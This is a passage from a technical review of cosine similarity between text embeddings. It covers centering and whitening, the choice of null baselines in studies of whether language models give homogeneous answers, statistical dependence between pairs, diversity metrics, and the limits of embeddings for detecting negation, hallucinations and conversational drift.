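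In a larger test of 38 encoders, removing the average direction clearly improved classification for 29 and clearly harmed it for none. Ren and colleagues acknowledge adding encoders whose average embedding was long after noticing that such encoders benefited, so the share that benefits is probably lower among encoders in general. MMTEB consists largely of classification and search tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about similarity scores.

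*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that whitening improved embeddings from BERT and LLaMA but worsened those from OpenAI, and concluded that it generally does not work for fine-tuned models. This is probably because contrastive training already gives more variance to directions that help distinguish texts. Whitening undoes this by scaling up directions in which texts hardly differ, including those that are mostly noise.

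### Which texts supply the average and the covariance

A correction computed from one kind of text may not suit another. Su and colleagues estimated their whitening from short, simple sentences similar to those in the STS Benchmark, and it raised BERT's score on that test from 59.0 to 68.2. Ono and colleagues estimated theirs from Wikipedia text, and BERT's score fell from 63.3 to 57.8. The two groups also used different layers of the network, so the choice of text may not fully explain the difference. However, Ono and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between the Wikipedia text and the test sentences lowered the scores of the SimCSE encoders.

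Ren and colleagues measured how much the average embedding from multilingual-e5-large-instruct changes between collections of text. The averages for English Wikipedia and for Wikipedia in ten languages had a cosine of 0.973, but centering the ten-language collection on the English average would still leave a baseline cosine of about 0.12 between unrelated texts. Their average dot product after centering equals the squared distance between their true average and the one subtracted. The two averages have lengths of 0.849 and 0.843, so this is about 0.04. The squared length of the part individual to each text is only 0.29, so the baseline is about 0.04/(0.04 + 0.29).

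Adding an instruction has a larger effect. When Ren and colleagues put "Classify the following text" in front of the same English sentences, the average embedding had a length of 0.926 and a cosine of 0.868 with the original average. By the same calculation, subtracting the original average from the new embeddings would leave a baseline cosine of about 0.6.

Text length has a similar effect. Liu and Shu subtracted the average embedding of the whole collection from the DeBERTa embeddings of their shortened Reddit comments. The mean pairwise cosine, H, was then 0.337 for comments cut to ten words, 0.026 at forty words and 0.321 at 150. The collection's average is close to the average for medium-length comments, so very short and very long comments each keep their own offset. Centering also did not remove the false difference between conservatives and liberals. With DeBERTa, the estimated difference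 grew from 4.0 to 8.9 standard deviations, though it became too imprecise to be statistically significant.

### Too few texts

Sampling noise is a minor problem for centering. If the reference texts are a random sample of the right kind of text, subtracting the average embedding of N of them leaves unrelated new texts with a cosine of roughly 1/N, so a few hundred are enough.

Whitening needs far more texts than centering because the covariance matrix of 768 dimensions contains 295,296 separate numbers. If the true variance is the same in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that estimates from 3,072 texts, four for each dimension, will still range from about 0.25 to 2.25 times the true value. Whitening would then stretch some directions three times as much as others because of noise alone. With 100,000 texts, as Ren and colleagues used, the range narrows to between 0.83 and 1.18,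 so noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the losses in their table.

If there are no more texts than dimensions, whitening them with their own average and covariance destroys all the information in the cosines. The embeddings of n texts, once centered, vary in at most n − 1 directions. If they vary in all of these, equalising the variance places the texts at the corners of a perfectly regular figure, and every pair has a cosine of exactly

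−1/(n − 1).

For three texts, this is an equilateral triangle with cosines of −0.5. For 50 answers from a chatbot, every cosine would be −0.02, whether the answers were near-paraphrases or unrelated. Only exact copies and other perfect dependencies between embeddings would still affect the cosines. Keeping fewer directions prevents this. So does adding a small constant to each variance, which Ono and colleagues do to keep the calculation stable. A better solution is to estimate the covariance from a large separate collection, if its texts resemble the answers.

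### How centering reversed a result

Doshi and Hauser's short-story experiment is among the best-known evidence that help from language models makes people's writing more alike. The original analysis computed each story's similarity to the other stories in its condition. This similarity was 0.56 standard deviations higher for writers who had seen one story idea from a language model than for unaided writers, using the standard deviation of the unaided stories.

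Liu and Shu embedded the 293 stories again with DeBERTa, mpnet and BGE. The table shows the effect of one AI idea in standard deviations, where a positive number means the assisted stories were more alike.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the other stories, raw embeddings | 0.29 to 0.50 |
| Mean pairwise cosine, raw embeddings | 0.58 to 1.03 |
| Mean pairwise cosine, centered, BGE | −0.39 |
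| Mean pairwise cosine, centered, DeBERTa | −0.30 |
| Mean pairwise cosine, centered, mpnet | −0.23 |
| Squared distance to the group's average | 0.29 to 0.52 |

The reduction in diversity from AI ideas appears with raw embeddings from all three encoders, including DeBERTa, whose embeddings have a very large shared component. After centering on the average of all the stories, the effect reverses for all three encoders, and the reversal is statistically significant for BGE and DeBERTa (p = 0.004 and 0.005). A researcher who centered the embeddings as a routine precaution could have reported that AI ideas make stories more diverse.

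Centering can reverse which of two pairs of embeddings has the higher cosine similarity. Suppose the average of a collection is (10, 0, 0). One pair, (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), is close to the average and has a raw cosine of 99/101, or 0.98. A second pair, (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), is further from the average and further apart, and has a raw cosine of 100/125, or 0.80. Centering turns the first pair into (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), with a cosine of −1, and the second into (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), with a cosine of 0.

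After centering, cosine similarity measures only whether two texts differ from the average in the same direction, because dividing by the vectors' lengths removes their distances from the average. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, and their centered vectors were 0.31 to 0.61 standard deviations shorter. Dividing by these short lengths made small differences between typical stories count as much as large differences between unusual ones.

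The choice of average contributed too, because two thirds of its weight came from the AI-assisted stories. If d is the distance between the average assisted story and the average unaided one, the overall average is d/3 from the first and 2d/3 from the second. After centering, the assisted stories share an offset with a squared length of d²/9, and the unaided stories share one of 4d²/9, which makes the unaided stories look more alike. Weighting both kinds of story equally would remove this imbalance, but not the effect of dividing by length. Centering each group on its own average would be worse, since it would remove the shared part that H is supposed to measure.

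### Distance to the group's average

Liu and Shu recommend measures that do not renormalise after centering. For a group with average c, one such measure is the average of

‖x − c‖²

over the texts in the group. A small value means that the texts are alike. Subtracting any vector m from all the texts also subtracts it from c, so the difference x − c stays the same. In the example, the first group's average is (10, 0, 0), and both of its vectors are at a squared distance of 1. The second group's average is (10, 2.5, 2.5), at a squared distance of 12.5 from each vector. These numbers are the same before and after centering.

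Liu and Shu measured each story's distance to the average of the other stories in its condition, so that the story did not affect the average it was compared with. The assisted stories were again more alike with every encoder (p < 0.022).

This agreement with the raw cosines is not independent confirmation. For n embeddings of length 1, the average squared distance to the group's average is

(1 − H)(n − 1)/n,

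so the distance is H in another form. It protects a study from the side effects of centering, but text length and generic wording affect it just as they affect H. The assisted stories were 10 to 17% longer, and with length controlled, DeBERTa's effect shrank to 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.06). The result for mpnet, which responded little to length on Reddit, is therefore better evidence that the assisted stories really were more alike. For other studies, Liu and Shu advise computing distances within length bands.

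### A decision not to whiten

Some researchers check whether whitening is needed before applying it. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, had GPT-5.2 judge whether a drug had caused a reported side effect. The model answered nine questions about each case and explained its answers. They compared its explanations with those of human experts using the cosine between embeddings from paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2, an encoder trained to compare texts.

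Explanations for unrelated questions, such as whether the drug came before the symptoms and whether objective evidence confirmed the symptoms, had cosine similarities of about 0.30 to 0.40. Heckmann and colleagues concluded that the embeddings were nearly isotropic and left whitening out of the main analysis.

The numbers do not support that reasoning. In an isotropic space, unrelated texts would have cosines close to zero, but here the baseline is 0.35. Some of that may be real similarity, since all the explanations concern drugs and side effects, but it still affects the scores. One of the study's measures converts a cosine c to (c + 1)/2, which gives unrelated explanations about 0.68. The average cosine between model and expert, 0.563, becomes only 0.78.

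A moderate baseline also doesn't show how variance is distributed. Elsewhere in the paper, Heckmann and colleagues report that a single principal direction accounted for 91.8% of the variance in their embeddings. They attribute this to the texts, which is plausible. For most questions, no more than 1.5% of the experts' explanations were unique, because the case reports repeatedly lacked the same information. With any encoder, the embeddings of a dataset containing only copies of two sentences would vary along a single direction.

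Leaving out whitening was probably still right. If Heckmann and colleagues had estimated the covariance from these explanations, whitening would have shrunk the main direction by a factor of about 90 relative to the average of the others. Small variations in the wording of standard sentences would then have dominated the cosines. No correction to the embeddings could have solved the underlying problem either. When the experts' explanations hardly vary, a high cosine shows that the model's explanation resembles the standard sentence, as Heckmann and colleagues acknowledge, but reveals little about the model's reasoning on the particular case.

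## Choosing a baseline: do language models give the same answers?

Whether a cosine of 0.8 between two chatbots' answers is high depends on what the score would be if the chatbots were not converging. No correction to the embeddings can show this. Statisticians call the distribution of scores expected without the claimed effect a null distribution, or null. Different nulls can lead to very different conclusions from the same data, as happened in a dispute over whether language models all give much the same answers.

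### Five possible nulls

Nulls differ in how much they hold fixed. The length-only placebo, for example, keeps only the lengths of the texts. For a chatbot's answers, the main options are these:

| Null | What the paired texts have in common | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Language and general style | The answers are on the same subject |
| Same topic | Also the subject | The answers respond to the same request |
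| Same prompt | Also the request | Some answers to the request are more alike than others, such as those from one model |
| Same prompt, different ideas | The request, but not the main idea | Some of the answers share an idea |
| Human answers to the same prompt | The request | Models' answers are more alike than people's |

Randomly paired texts are the easiest baseline to exceed because they are usually about different topics. Two strangers writing about sourdough will produce more similar texts than if one of them wrote about income tax. Liu and Shu's randomly paired Reddit comments are closer to a same-topic baseline because they all came from two political forums.

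Human answers don't fit neatly into this order, because the request is the same but the ideas vary as much as people's ideas do. They are the most relevant baseline for the usual worry about homogeneity, that people who rely on models will encounter a narrower range of ideas than they would get from one another.

### The original finding

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to the broadcaster KQED. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They selected 100 of them and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. The main results cover 25 of those models. They embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

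To measure how much each model repeated itself, the researchers averaged the cosines between all pairs of its 50 answers to a request. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average cosine ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They gave a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers.

Some answers matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Since both models come from the same developer, this is weak evidence that models from different developers give similar answers. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also shared several phrases in their descriptions of iPhone cases.

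Jiang and colleagues then tried to increase variety by raising the temperature to 2, which makes a model's choice of each token more random. (This setting is unrelated to the temperature in contrastive training.) To keep the text coherent, they used min-p sampling, which excludes tokens that are much less likely than the top candidate. They report that 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7 and 61.2% had one above 0.8, and they conclude that developers need to address the problem in training.

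### A more demanding null

Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the answers of 43 of these models from Jiang's group and tested them against stricter baselines. They first confirmed that answers to different prompts have a median cosine of about 0.11. Such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Almost any two answers to the same prompt would be more alike than such a pair.

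The researchers then looked for answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. For 50 prompts, they grouped the embeddings with clustering algorithms and compared answers from different groups. For 15 prompts, they had the language model Claude Fable 5 assign each of 100 answers per prompt to one main idea, without using embeddings.

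| Pairs | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not reported | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, original result with min-p | not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

A cosine of 0.8 is higher than 99.95% of scores between answers to different prompts, but higher than only 68% to 80% of scores between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same prompt. The shared prompt does not explain all of it, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because the original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the answers with different ideas.

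That ratio is uncertain because 61.2% may be a share of prompts rather than pairs. The min-p heatmap appears to use the same method as the main result, which averages the cosines for each prompt and then counts the averages above 0.8. If so, 61.2% should be compared with the share of prompts whose different-idea pairs averaged more than 0.8. That share was 22% with clusters and 7% with labels, so the remaining effect would be larger than Schaeffer and colleagues suggest.

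However, the original figure compares answers from a single model, while most of the different-idea pairs combine answers from two different models. A model's style might explain part of the gap. Style made almost no difference between answers to different prompts (the median similarity was 0.111 within models and 0.109 across them), but it could matter more when the answers are about the same subject.

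A null can also be too strict. The different-idea pairs are all texts by language models, so if all chatbots share a style, that style raises the null as well as the scores under test. This comparison therefore can't detect a shared style, though a reader might reasonably count it as homogeneity.

Nor does the null show how often answers ought to share an idea. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of same-idea pairs and 20% of different-idea pairs exceed 0.8. If 61% of all pairs do, the share q of pairs with the same idea follows from

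0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.61,

which gives q = 0.68. Whether 68% is unusually high depends on how often people's answers would share an idea. The real distributions also overlap a good deal. Given one same-idea pair and one different-idea pair, the same-idea pair had the higher cosine in about 73% of cases for the median prompt, where guessing would achieve 50%.

Jiang and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. In discussing their paper's limitations, they acknowledge that embedding similarity may not capture the full range of creative variation in answers.

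### Labels instead of embeddings

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues wrote that the answers from 25 models formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Their evidence was a plot of the embeddings reduced to two dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues made such plots for metaphors on twelve topics, the two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variance.

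They also tested the claim without embeddings. Claude Fable 5 read 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models and 2,150 answers from the 43 original models, and recorded what each answer compares time to. An answer can contain several comparisons, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Time compared to | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
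| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The labels contradict the description of two clusters, but they strengthen the case for convergence on this prompt. Many of the rarer metaphors come from 132 new answers that offer a list of metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% use a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues summarise such shares as an effective number:

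effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of metaphor i. Ten equally common metaphors have an effective number of 10. The 617 answers have one of 1.86, which is below the 2 that two equal clusters would give.

The labels look reliable. Another instance of a language model read 100 answers from each collection without seeing the labels. The main metaphor it named was among the recorded ones for all 100 new answers and 96 of the 100 original ones. Both readers were language models, but a person can easily check whether a text compares time to a river.

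Metaphors about time share a main idea more often than metaphors about most other topics. Claude Fable 5 also labelled the main idea of 100 metaphors on each of the twelve topics. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature. The median across topics was about a third.

Cosines matched these differences only roughly. The most common idea accounted for 41% of the metaphors about love and 24% of those about hope, so by the labels the metaphors about love were more repetitive. The average cosines within each model suggest the opposite, at 0.769 for love and 0.839 for hope.

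### The missing human baseline

Neither the cosines nor the labels show whether people would give more varied answers. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a group of people might choose it as often as language models do. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts, but left the submissions out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

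*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, by Xaver Davey and colleagues, comes closest to filling this gap. Davey and colleagues selected 390 prompts in 13 languages from a collection of conversations in which volunteers had written the answers. Most of the prompts had about three human answers. The researchers gave the same prompts to 23 models and used the same encoder as Jiang and colleagues.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average cosine |
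|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Comparing different models with different people is fairest, because the same-model figure compares text by one author with text by several. The gap here is 0.093, and it appeared in all 13 languages except Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The other eight all involved very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English.

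This is good evidence that different models' answers are more alike than people's. The size of the gap is less certain because the models' answers were much longer than the human ones, and Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length only for answers from the same model.

The human average of 0.657 is also below the median of 0.70 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for model answers with different ideas. This could mean that a shared style among models raises the different-idea null, although the two studies used different prompts and languages.

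Other studies have also found less variety in models' answers than in people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which models' answers to standard creativity tasks were much more alike than people's, even after controlling for the structure of the answers. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that no model matched the variety of human answers in a study of which colours people associate with words.

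Human answers can also show how close a model is to people in general. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compares answers to analogy questions and reports an average cosine of 0.825 between the average embeddings of GPT-5-mini's answers and people's answers. To get a reference level, the researchers split the human answers into random halves 1,000 times and compared the average embeddings of the two halves. The halves should be about as large as the model's sample, because averaging more answers reduces noise and so tends to raise the cosine.

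### Does it matter which model one asks?

Models could be more alike than people and still differ from one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, by Ziliang Qiu and colleagues, compares 18 models on 279 prompts. With a Qwen encoder, the average cosine distance was 0.101 between answers from the same model, 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.895 between random answers. Qiu and colleagues combine the three distances into one score:

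N = (random − different models) / (random − same model).

The score N is 1 when two models' answers are as similar as two answers from one model, and 0 when they are only as similar as random texts. Here N is 0.719/0.794, or 0.905, so the models look almost interchangeable.

But N depends on random pairs, the least demanding baseline. Replacing 0.895 with 0.30, the distance that corresponds to different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, would lower N to 0.62. This is only an illustration, because the encoders differ. In raw distance, answers from different models are 74% further apart than answers from the same model.

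The models also differed more in wording than their embeddings suggest. N was 0.505 and 0.341 for two measures of shared wording, and 0.115 for the way answers begin. Of the 21 measures that changed significantly between 2024 and 2026, 14 showed different models' answers moving further apart, even as the answers' embeddings converged. Patel and colleagues' finding that models have become more alike may therefore hold for the general content of answers but not for their details.

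Jiang and colleagues' count of about eight models among the 50 most similar answers to a query also needs a baseline. The count would be 1 if the models were completely distinct. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the count for the opposite extreme, where the models are indistinguishable. In a random draw of 50 of the 1,250 answers, each of the 25 models has about a 0.125 chance of being absent, so the expected number of models is 25 × 0.875, or about 21.9.

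They call this a heuristic, since the most similar answers are not a random draw. But if the text of an answer didn't depend on which model wrote it, any 50 answers chosen by their text alone would come from 21.9 models on average. A count of eight therefore shows that the models are still distinguishable. It doesn't show whether answers from 25 people would be more mixed or less mixed.

### Pairs are not independent observations

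Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, but each answer belongs to 49 of them, so one odd answer lowers 49 cosines at once. Let v be the variance of a single cosine and w the covariance between two cosines that have an answer in common. The variance of the mean pairwise cosine, H, is then

2(v + 2(n − 2)w) / (n(n − 1)).

With n = 50, v = 0.01 and w = 0.003, the standard error of H is 0.016. A researcher who treats the pairs as independent leaves out the term with w and gets 0.003, less than a fifth of the correct value.

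Answers to the same prompt also share that prompt. A study with 100 prompts and 50 answers to each has 122,500 cosines per model, but for a claim about requests in general, the sample size is 100. To account for this, Davey and colleagues compute one average for the models and one for the people on each prompt, then test the 390 differences.

A more flexible method is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with a new sample:

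1. Draw as many prompts as the study has, at random and with replacement, and keep all the answers to each prompt drawn.
2. Recompute the result, such as the difference in H between models and people.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval.

Researchers usually don't need to resample the answers as well, because chance differences between answers already affect each prompt's value. If a study has only one prompt, such as the metaphor about time, they have to resample the answers instead, and the interval then applies only to that prompt.

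Resampled answers include copies, and two copies of an answer have a cosine of 1. Two draws pick the same answer with probability 1/n, so unless the researcher removes these pairs, H rises on average to

H + (1 − H)/n.

For 50 answers with an H of 0.70, this is only 0.706. For three human answers with an H of 0.657, it is 0.771. That is higher than the average of 0.750 between different models, so the error would make people look more repetitive than models.

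Conclusions about language models in general also depend on which models a study includes. Schaeffer and colleagues computed confidence intervals by leaving out one model at a time. Models from the same developer are often similar, so it may be safer to leave out all of one developer's models at a time.

### Mean cosine, effective rank and Vendi score

H measures how tightly a set of answers clusters, but not whether the answers form a few groups or vary in many ways. Two other measures apply the effective-number formula to the directions of the embedding space.

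For the effective rank, the embeddings are centered and pᵢ is the share of their variance along principal direction i. The Vendi score, proposed by Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng, leaves out the centering when it uses the cosine, so pᵢ is the share of the normalised embeddings' total squared length along direction i. These pᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of all cosines, including each answer's cosine of 1 with itself, after dividing the matrix by n, the number of answers.

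The following sets of four answers are invented.

| Set | Cosines | H | Effective rank | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical river metaphors and two identical thief metaphors | 1 within each kind, 0.70 between them | 0.80 | 1 | 1.53 |
| Four different metaphors | 0.80 for every pair | 0.80 | 3 | 1.80 |
| Four rewordings of one river metaphor | 0.98 for every pair | 0.98 | 3 | 1.10 |

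In the first set, the eigenvalues after division by 4 are 0.85, 0.15, 0 and 0. The Vendi score is therefore exp(−0.85 log 0.85 − 0.15 log 0.15), or 1.53. The effective rank is 1 because the two kinds of answer differ along a single direction.

H does not distinguish the first two sets, although one contains two metaphors and the other four. The effective rank distinguishes them, but it gives the same value to four different metaphors as to four rewordings of a single metaphor, because it does not depend on how far apart the answers are. The Vendi score ranks the three sets in a sensible order.

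However, the Vendi score does not count ideas. Four answers expressing four different ideas would score only 2.18 if every pair had a cosine of 0.70, the typical value for different ideas. Like H, the score depends on the encoder's baseline and must be compared with a null.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, time was the least diverse of the twelve topics by average cosine similarity within each model, but the second most diverse by effective rank. Most metaphors about time had similar embeddings, and the small remaining differences pointed in many directions.

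Effective rank can also rise without a clear increase in the number of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of all the models' pooled answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of labelled ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. This count may understate the increase, because it included an idea only if at least ten of the 100 labelled answers expressed it, and the share of answers without such an idea rose from 20% to roughly 40%.

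## Which differences in meaning the score detects and misses

Cosine similarity tracks topic and general content fairly well, but it often misses a false statement in an otherwise plausible answer. A high score may reflect a shared topic, wording, style, opinion or set of facts, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. To find out, researchers can change one of these and see how the score responds, or compare scores with the judgements of people or language models.

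### Small changes that reverse the meaning

"The bank approved the loan" and "The bank did not approve the loan" have opposite meanings but share nearly all their words. Swapping two people's roles ("The nurse corrected the doctor" and "The doctor corrected the nurse") or changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg also changes the meaning while keeping most or all of the words. If the embedding is an average of GloVe vectors, the nurse and doctor sentences have a cosine of exactly 1, because they contain the same words. BERT and models derived from it can give them different embeddings, since a token's vector depends on its context, but the difference may be small.

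How well the score detects negation depends largely on the encoder's training pairs. The SimCSE version trained on contradictory statements learns to give a sentence and its negation less similar embeddings. Training on looser pairs, such as questions with their answers, does little to teach this, because most wrong candidates in a batch are about other subjects and the encoder can reject them by topic alone. Sensitivity to negation therefore probably varies a good deal between encoders, and a researcher whose claim depends on it should test the encoder directly.

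A simple test uses three texts: an original x, a paraphrase p that keeps the meaning but changes most of the words, and an altered version v that changes the meaning but few of the words. The encoder passes if

cos(x, p) > cos(x, v).

Random guessing would pass half the time, and an encoder that relied on shared words would nearly always fail. The share of passes is more informative than the average cosine between x and v, because a cosine of 0.85 is low for some encoders and high for others. A test for stance can use an x and p that argue for the same policy with different reasons, and a v that argues against it using the same vocabulary as x.

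Small changes are harder to detect in long texts. Suppose that an answer's embedding is the average of its sentence embeddings, that any two different sentences in it have a cosine of 0.5, and that negating a sentence leaves it with a cosine of 0.9 to the original. If the answer is only one sentence long, its score falls from 1 to 0.9. If it has ten sentences and one is negated, the cosine between the two versions is

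(9 × 1 + 0.9 + 90 × 0.5) / (10 + 90 × 0.5) = 54.9/55 = 0.998.

The next table gives the same calculation for two other changes.

| Change to a ten-sentence answer | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|
| One sentence negated | 0.998 |
| One sentence replaced by a different claim on the same subject | 0.991 |
| Every sentence reworded, with a cosine of 0.9 to its original | 0.982 |

The faithful rewording gets the lowest score. Real encoders will give different numbers, but the example shows why a high cosine similarity between two long answers is weak evidence that they agree on any particular point.

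### False answers that stay close to the source

Factual errors are the best-documented failure. Many chatbots retrieve documents and base their answers on them, and developers would like to detect hallucinations, which here means statements that the documents don't support. One approach is to embed the answer and each document and compute

score = 1 − (highest cosine between the answer and any document),

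on the assumption that an unsupported answer will lie further from its sources.

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested this approach on four datasets. The main test averaged the cosine score with two other scores. One came from a network that estimates whether a document implies each sentence of the answer, and the other was the share of the answer's words that had no close match in the documents.

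The test sets the share of false answers that the detector has to catch. If the target is 95% and 600 answers are known to be false, the threshold is the 31st-lowest of their scores, so that 570 of them reach it. The false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that also reach the threshold. A detector that flagged 95% of all answers at random would have a false-positive rate of 95%.

| Dataset | Origin of the false answers | False answers caught | False-positive rate |
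|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The score separated false answers from correct ones perfectly on Natural Questions, but this was an easier test because each false answer belonged to another question. False answers averaged 0.493 and correct ones 0.110. On HaluEval, where the false answers did address the question, the averages were 0.332 and 0.302. Catching 95% of the false answers there required a threshold of 0.060, and every correct answer also scored above it, so the false-positive rate was 100%. The cosine alone gave the same rate with both BGE-base and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

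A target of 95% is demanding because a few false answers that closely follow a document are enough to lower the threshold. But a lower target didn't help much. When the detector had to catch only 80% of the false answers on HaluEval, it still flagged 90.2% of the correct ones, which is worse than flagging answers at random. Sinha did not investigate why, but perhaps some false answers repeated more of the document's wording than the correct answers did.

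Other methods can detect these errors. Sinha gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the document and the answer, and asked whether the answer was faithful. It caught 67% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct ones (an appendix gives 11%). These figures are not directly comparable with the 100%, because GPT-4o-mini missed a third of the errors. But Sinha estimates that the embedding method, if set to catch 67% of the false answers, would still flag about 78% of the correct ones. GPT-4o-mini is clearly better, though a developer who needs to catch nearly every error could not rely on it in this form.

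On HaluEval, a combination of two networks that judge whether one text implies another caught 93.2% of the false answers with a false-positive rate of 57%. That false-positive rate is too high for most uses, but the result is far better than chance, so Sinha's conclusion that all methods based on semantic similarity fail on HaluEval is too strong. The results for the other datasets are also less certain because they rely on few correct texts. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts contained errors, which leaves only about 19 correct ones. The RAGTruth rate is based on 65 correct answers and has a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 95%.

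The tested answers come from models released between 2020 and 2023. Sinha expects errors to become harder to detect as models improve, because the errors become more plausible. In a manual check of 30 examples from each of two datasets, 73% of GPT-3's errors were invented biographical facts, while 87% of ChatGPT's were subtle rewordings or faulty inferences. But GPT-3 was writing biographies and ChatGPT was answering questions, so the difference may be due to the task as well as the model. Current models may make fewer errors, or different ones, and only a test on their answers could show whether embeddings detect them.

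Comparing a model's answers only with one another cannot reveal errors they share. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 got one question wrong in all seven languages. Supporting a claim about accuracy requires checking the answers against a source or an answer key.

### When an answer key helps

Embeddings detect errors much better when the texts are short and one of them is the correct answer. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) removed the answer choices from 2,576 medical exam questions and had twelve language models answer in their own words. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The cosine similarity between each answer and the correct one, computed with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, averaged 0.695 for answers the judge accepted and 0.284 for those it rejected.

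The AUC summarises the separation as the probability that a randomly chosen accepted answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect separation. For these answers it was 0.871. The keys averaged only 3.4 words, so a wrong answer usually named a different disease or drug and shared few words with the key. A count of shared words, weighted by rarity, did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.835.

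The AUC fell to 0.734 in a second task, in which the models saw only the answer choices and tried to reconstruct the question. This means that a rejected reconstruction scored higher than an accepted one in about a quarter of comparisons. Accepted reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.571 with the original question, and rejected ones averaged 0.431. The original questions averaged 82 words, and a reconstruction could describe a patient with similar symptoms but test different knowledge. Such differences seem to affect the embedding less than a wrong diagnosis in a three-word answer does.

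### Conversations that drift apart

Cosine similarity works well when texts differ in their main topic. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three instances of a language model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. They embedded each block of ten rounds with text-embedding-3-large. On average, the last 500 rounds had a cosine distance of only 0.192 from the first ten, although the models kept introducing new words. Kong and colleagues interpret this as a narrowing of meaning.

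To check that interpretation, they took 1,500 ten-round segments from fifteen conversations by five models and computed the distance for every pair. They sorted the pairs by distance, divided them into five equal groups and drew 40 from each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read the 200 pairs and rated from 1 to 5 how similar the two segments in each pair were in overall meaning, with instructions to ignore shared wording, style and length. Neither judge saw the distances, the names of the models that wrote the segments, or the hypothesis.

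The Spearman correlation between cosine distance and rated similarity was −0.861 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.717 for Claude Opus 5. The correlations are negative because a larger distance should mean less similarity. They are strong for text of this length, and they show that the distances reflect differences a reader can find in the conversations.

It is less clear whether those differences go beyond topic. The judges also rated the overlap between dominant topics from 1 to 3. Cosine distance correlated with these ratings at −0.751 and −0.731, so for Claude Opus 5 it tracked topic about as well as overall meaning. The coarser scale creates many ties, which makes the two kinds of correlation hard to compare.

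The check also mostly covers comparisons that the study doesn't use. Kong and colleagues base their main results on segments of the same conversation and on parallel conversations by the same model. Only about 7% of the possible pairs among the 1,500 segments come from the same conversation, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 13 such pairs. Another 80% come from two different models. Conversations by two different models are probably easier to tell apart than two stages of one conversation, so the correlations may overstate how well the cosine measures drift within a conversation.

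Incoherent text can make the distance misleadingly low or high. When Kong and colleagues raised Phi-4's temperature from 0 to 2, its vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but the average distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Models tend to write incoherently at such a high temperature, and long stretches of mixed-up words may all have similar embeddings, so the low distance doesn't necessarily mean that the model kept repeating an idea. They also trained a model to produce more diverse output. The distance between conversations increased, but in the transcripts, each conversation had degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. The 200 rated pairs came only from the standard conversations, so the validation doesn't apply to these cases.

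### Different ways to solve a problem

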